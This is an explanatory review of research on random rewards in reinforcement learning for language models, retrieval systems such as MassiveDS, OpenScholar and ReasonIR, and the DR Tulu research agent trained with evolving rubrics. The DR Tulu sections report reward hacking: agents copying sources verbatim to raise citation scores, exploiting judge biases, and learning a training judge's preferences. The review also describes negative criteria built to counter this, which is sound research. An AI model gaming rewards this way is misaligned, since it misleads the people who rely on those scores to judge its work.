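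The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues use as their clean test. It improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan's team attributes this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, much as Shao's team does.

### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked questions by generating school-style arithmetic problems. They trained successive public checkpoints of OLMo 2 to see when in a model's development random rewards begin to work.

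Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, both correct and random rewards had little effect on accuracy. By the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. The model then entered mid-training, a shorter stage on selected, more task-focused data. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

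Four of the eight runs behind that average ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. The effect also did not last as mid-training continued. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This instability may help explain why the finished OLMo2-7B gained so little from random rewards in Shao's experiments, though those used a different test.

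In another experiment, Mao and colleagues generated one set of rollouts from the last pretraining checkpoint and another from the first mid-training checkpoint. They then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times.

| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
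| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

On the rollouts from the mid-training checkpoint, the two learners gained 13.7 and 2.9 points. Chen's explanation can't account for that difference, because both learners saw the same correct answers, mistakes and mislabelled rewards, so something about the learner itself must matter. Mao and colleagues argue that Shao's explanation fails here too, but this objection is weaker because Shao's team expects the effect to depend on a model's existing habits.

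The best runs make the results look more dramatic than the averages do. The highest score in the table, 80.0%, comes from a group of runs that gained only 4.5 points on average.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. One mid-training checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems before this training, and the best of 32 runs raised that to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The rollouts contained no correct answers to reinforce, so the successful runs must have changed how the model approaches such tasks in general.

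Mao and colleagues measure reachability, which they define as the highest expected score that a given set of training methods can get from a model within a fixed budget. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the average gain across runs that use them sets a minimum for what the model can reach without being taught the answers. The best run's gain doesn't set such a minimum, because identifying that run requires the answer key.

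They allow that the improvement could be superficial, for example if the model only became more reliable at producing answers it could already find. Their results rule out memorised test questions as the only cause of gains from random rewards, but they don't rule out familiarity with the type of problem, which mid-training may well have increased.

### Random rewards as a control

Whatever its cause, the effect gives researchers an easy way to check new training methods. Random rewards normally teach a model little. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward checks in *Checking the Checkers*. They report that, in theory, a model should only drift aimlessly when rewards carry no signal, and that models in code generation experiments learned nothing from such rewards. If a model does improve under random rewards, some of its improvement under correct rewards probably also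 comes from something other than the information in the rewards.

Shao and colleagues recommend using random rewards as a control. In their main experiment, ground-truth rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. That difference is a better measure of what the correct answers contributed than the full gain. Wu and colleagues also advise using uncontaminated tests. Oertell and colleagues use random rewards to check the training algorithm itself, since an unbiased algorithm should leave the score unchanged on average when rewards are random.

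However, a single random-reward run is a poor control because results vary so much between seeds. A useful comparison needs several seeds for each reward and should report the average alongside the best run.

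## From retrieval to rewards for research agents, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Shao's homepage listed the "synergy between information retrieval and generative models" as a main research interest. Shao's first papers on the subject dealt with how to store and find text. Later ones returned to the question of what to reward, this time for long reports that have no answer key.

### How a model answers with retrieved passages

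A language model normally answers from what training stored in its weights. With retrieval, it can also read passages from a datastore, a searchable collection of text. A second model, the retriever, converts every passage into a vector (a list of numbers) in advance. It then converts the question into a vector and selects the passages whose vectors are closest to it in direction. The language model reads these passages, followed by the question, and writes its answer.

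### MassiveDS

Most earlier studies of retrieval-based language models used a datastore of a few billion tokens from one source, such as Wikipedia. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), Shao, He and colleagues asked whether answers keep improving as the datastore grows. They built MassiveDS, an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. About 83% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, encyclopedias, forum answers and code.

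To avoid building and searching a separate datastore for each size tested, the team indexed and searched the full collection once, kept a long list of results for each question, and simulated smaller datastores by deleting results at random. For example, if the full search returns 1,000 passages, keeping each with a probability of 0.1 simulates a datastore a tenth of the size and leaves about 100 passages. The best three of those are almost certainly the three that a real datastore of that size would have returned. The method cut the computation by more than a factor of ten.

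The table gives scores for Llama 2 7B, which read the top three passages for each question.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the first two tests, scores kept rising as the datastore grew. Llama 2 7B with fewer than 100 billion tokens to search beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B when neither used retrieval.

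Retrieval helped less on MMLU and MedQA, where it never lifted a smaller model above a larger one. Pythia, an older family of open models, stayed near chance on both tests even with the MassiveDS datastore. Shao and colleagues suggest that these tests depend more on reasoning than on recall, and that MassiveDS lacks the textbooks and medical literature that would help.

A datastore can also contain the test material, so the team removed passages that overlapped heavily with it. The strictness of this filter made little difference to results on Natural Questions but a much larger difference to how well the model predicted ordinary text, which suggests that part of the gain in prediction came from near-copies.

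Building a datastore takes far less computation than training on the same text, but each answer then takes more because the model has to read a longer prompt. The retriever also often found useful passages but ranked them too low. When the team used the correct answers to reorder 500 retrieved passages, scores on the two factual tests rose well above those achieved with a real reranking model.

### OpenScholar

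*OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) applied retrieval to questions about scientific literature. Shao and Jacqueline He are credited with equal contributions after the first author, Akari Asai. Part of the motivation was that GPT-4o, answering without retrieval, invented 78–90% of the papers it cited.

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. For each question, its retriever selects 100 passages, and the system adds papers from a web search and from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. A reranker then processes the question together with each passage, which is slower than comparing vectors but more accurate. For questions that need several papers, the language model receives the ten best passages.

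The model drafts an answer with citations and writes up to three comments on it. If a comment is about missing material, the system searches again. The model revises the answer for each comment, then checks that claims have supporting citations and adds any that are missing. The team ran this process with Llama 3.1 70B to produce training examples for a smaller model, OpenScholar-8B. Revision didn't always help, as the model that filtered these examples chose the first draft over the revised answer about 20% of the time.

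For the main comparison, experts wrote 100 computer science questions that each require several papers to answer. Other experts listed the key points that a good answer should contain, 4.4 per question on average. A language model graded each answer, basing 60% of the correctness score on these points and 40% on general qualities such as length and use of citations.

| System | Correctness | Citation accuracy | Cost per question |
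|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2, a literature agent using GPT-4o | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

Ordinary retrieval from the datastore accounts for 7.4 of the 12.7 points GPT-4o gained, and the rest of the OpenScholar process accounts for 5.3. OpenScholar-8B beat PaperQA2 on correctness at no more than a hundredth of the cost. But Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2 without access to paywalled papers, which may have lowered its score.

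Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with experts' answers, preferring OpenScholar-8B's 51% of the time and the GPT-4o version's 70% of the time. Length may have influenced their preferences. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the two systems' answers averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human ones, but the researchers attribute the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in February 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers emphasise that language models cannot fully automate this kind of work.

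### ReasonIR

In *ReasonIR* (2025), Shao, co-first author Rui Qiao and colleagues returned to the retriever. Standard training data for retrievers pairs short factual questions, about 20 tokens long, with passages that state the answer. A retriever can learn to handle these by matching words or topics.

Matching by topic fails when the useful passage shares only a principle with the question. Someone who asks why a skater spins faster with folded arms could learn the answer from a passage on collapsing stars, because both involve conservation of angular momentum. The retriever would return articles about skating instead.

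Shao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write harder training data. They gave the model documents with educational value and told it to consider the background knowledge, common solution methods and realistic situations before writing a question. The question had to be difficult and make sense without the document. The document then served as the correct result for that question. They also generated much longer questions, of 300 to 2,000 words, with matching documents.

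Training moves a question's vector towards the useful passage and away from unhelpful ones. The retriever already ranks obviously irrelevant passages low, so training on them improves it little. Training on hard negatives, passages that look relevant but do not help, is more useful. Researchers usually take these from the high-ranking wrong results of an existing retriever, but existing retrievers do badly on these questions, and some of the supposedly wrong results may be useful. The team had the language model write the hard negatives instead. Asking for the question and the negative together produced short, easy negatives, so they asked for the negative in a separate step.

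They tested the result on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right passage for a question takes reasoning. The score, out of 100, measures the ranking of the first ten results.

| Retriever | Original question | Question expanded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| Contriever | 11.1 | 22.5 |
| GritLM-7B | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 | 29.9 |

A reranker raised ReasonIR-8B's score further, to 36.9, the best result on BRIGHT at the time. Expanding the question with GPT-4 nearly doubled the score of BM25, a word-matching method, probably because GPT-4 had already worked out and named the relevant principle. The expansion cut ReasonIR's lead over BM25 from 9.6 points to 3.4.

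The hard questions were generated from documents in BRIGHT's own collection, but the team's tests suggest that seeing those documents in training was not enough to improve the retriever's score. Training on easy questions generated from the same documents lowered the score slightly, from 23.2 to 22.3, whereas training on the hard questions raised it to 24.4.

ReasonIR, retrieving from a filtered version of MassiveDS, also improved answers on other tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1% on MMLU without retrieval, 72.0% with Contriever and 75.0% with ReasonIR. The MassiveDS study had used a version of Contriever, which is probably part of the reason its gains on MMLU were small. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.3% without retrieval to 38.4% with ReasonIR. It reached only 35.4% when it first expanded the questions, perhaps because a small model expands such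 questions poorly.

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes later retrievers built from diffusion language models, which use the context on both sides of a word. ReasonIR used a version of Llama modified to do the same.

### DR Tulu and evolving rubrics

A deep research agent plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Before late 2025, developers of open agents mostly trained them with RLVR on questions with short answers, because a program can check those answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent directly on long reports. Shao and Asai led the project, and Shao also worked on the training method, data, infrastructure and evaluation.

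The reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. A language model acting as judge grades a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the grades combine as follows:

score = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1 to naming a certain study, 1 to explaining its method and −1 to copying text from sources. A report that names the study, half explains the method and copies text scores (1 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. GRPO uses this score as the rollout's reward.

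The result depends on the quality of the criteria. If every question uses the same general rubric, the agent can learn to exploit the judge's biases. A language model can write a rubric for each question from memory, but these rubrics tend to be vague. "The response should discuss benchmarks" rewards a passing mention or even an invented fact, while "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" does not. In the team's analysis, only 22% of the criteria written from memory specified facts in this way, compared with 56% of those written after a web search.

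Even a good rubric can't anticipate everything that an agent will try during training. Shao and colleagues therefore revise the rubrics as the agent changes:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model uses the results to write initial criteria. These stay in place throughout.
2. During training, the agent writes eight reports on a question, running its own searches for each.
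3. A rubric generator reads all eight reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It writes new positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative criteria for faults.
4. The judge grades the eight reports on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. The system deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same grade. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their grades and keeps at most five.

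The negative criteria are meant to stop reward hacking. For instance, an agent can earn a high citation score by copying its sources word for word. Once such copying appears in some reports, the generator can add a criterion against it.

In a small demonstration, the team trained Qwen3-8B without search tools on a single request to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the paper mention the first work to propose the technique. Some responses contained Python, a habit Shao's team had found in Qwen2.5-Math. One included code to load a file of survey answers and remove duplicates, as if the request were about a questionnaire. With evolving rubrics, the rubric generator added criteria against irrelevant code, and responses with code became less common than under the fixed rubric.

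### What makes a rubric informative

In the paper, Shao and 20 co-authors give two views on what makes a reward informative. One is that a criterion must distinguish between the agent's current reports. The team removes criteria on which every report gets the same grade because "they offer no discriminative value". Under GRPO, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

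But a criterion can separate reports without measuring their quality. If the judge graded reports on a criterion at random, the grades would vary widely, and the ranking by standard deviation would favour that criterion. The method therefore still depends on the generator writing sensible criteria and the judge grading reliably.

The other view is that the judge and the rubric generator need information that the agent lacked when it wrote the report, such as search results and competing reports. The team argues that such information can improve a judge "far beyond what infinite reasoning tokens alone can achieve". Their experiments support giving the generator search results but don't compare this with letting the judge reason for longer.

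### Results

DR Tulu-8B started from Qwen3-8B. The team first trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples, most written by GPT-5, and then trained it with reinforcement learning and evolving rubrics for 4,000 steps over 70 days. They tested it on four benchmarks of long answers, covering scientific literature (ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA), health (HealthBench) and general topics (DeepResearchBench).

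| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitation training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
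| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

The paper reports an average of 53.9 after imitation training, but its four scores average 54.5. Based on that figure, imitation accounts for 22.6 points of the improvement and reinforcement learning for 11.1.

DR Tulu's 15.6-point lead over Tongyi, the best earlier open agent, comes mostly from citations. Tongyi's reports had none, so it scored zero on the two citation measures that make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score. On the other half, which covers content, it was less than three points behind. Without the citation measures, DR Tulu's average lead would be about six points. Citations are valuable in a research report, but the 15.6-point lead is weak evidence of which agent finds better material.

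DR Tulu also has a slightly higher average score than OpenAI Deep Research, entirely because of its lead on ScholarQA-CS2. It scores slightly lower on the other three benchmarks, though the team tested OpenAI's system on only 100 questions for two of them. The cost difference is much clearer, at an estimated $0.0019 per question for DR Tulu and $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

The team also worked with medical experts to write 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search found more of the correct facts than DR Tulu. DR Tulu was competitive on the quality of its evidence and on how well its sources supported its claims.

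### Which parts of the method mattered

To compare types of rubric, the team trained an earlier version of the agent for 500 steps with each. The average score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with a general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. The gain with search-based rubrics came mainly from ScholarQA-CS2, which rose by 9.4 points, while the other three scores changed by between −1.7 and +0.4. Longer training improved all four benchmarks, so 500 steps may be too few to judge the rubrics.

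Evolving rubrics, the most distinctive part of the method, gave a modest gain of up to two points over fixed search-based rubrics, and the gap widened as training went on.

The team also trained the agent with random rewards, the control that Shao had recommended in *Spurious Rewards*. Both kinds of search-based rubric did better than random rewards, so the improvement does not come only from the side effects of training that had raised Qwen's mathematics scores.

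Separate rewards for format, number of searches and citations contributed less. When the team switched off the citation reward at step 650, the average at step 1,300 was 61.2, compared with 60.6 when they left it on. They conclude that the rubrics drive the gains. But citation quality later fell in the main run, and they switched the citation reward back on for the last 650 steps.

### Reliance on a model as judge

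GPT-4.1-mini graded the reports during training and GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving rubrics, so the agent might have been learning from stronger models. To check, the team used Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, for both tasks. After 1,000 steps the agent averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models were used. A stronger judge is therefore not essential at this stage, although both runs began with the imitation training.

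A larger problem is that a higher reward in training did not always mean a better agent. When the team skipped imitation training, the agent earned higher rewards than the standard version but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest it may have learned the preferences of the training judge. They also suspect that when all the reports in a group are poor, the judge chooses among them based on superficial features. Within a single run, however, higher rewards usually went with better benchmark scores.

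The benchmarks also use language models as judges, and ResearchQA uses GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that graded the training reports. Learning what that judge scores highly could explain some of the gain there. This explanation is less likely for the other three benchmarks, which have different judges and where reinforcement learning added between 6.4 and 16.0 points.
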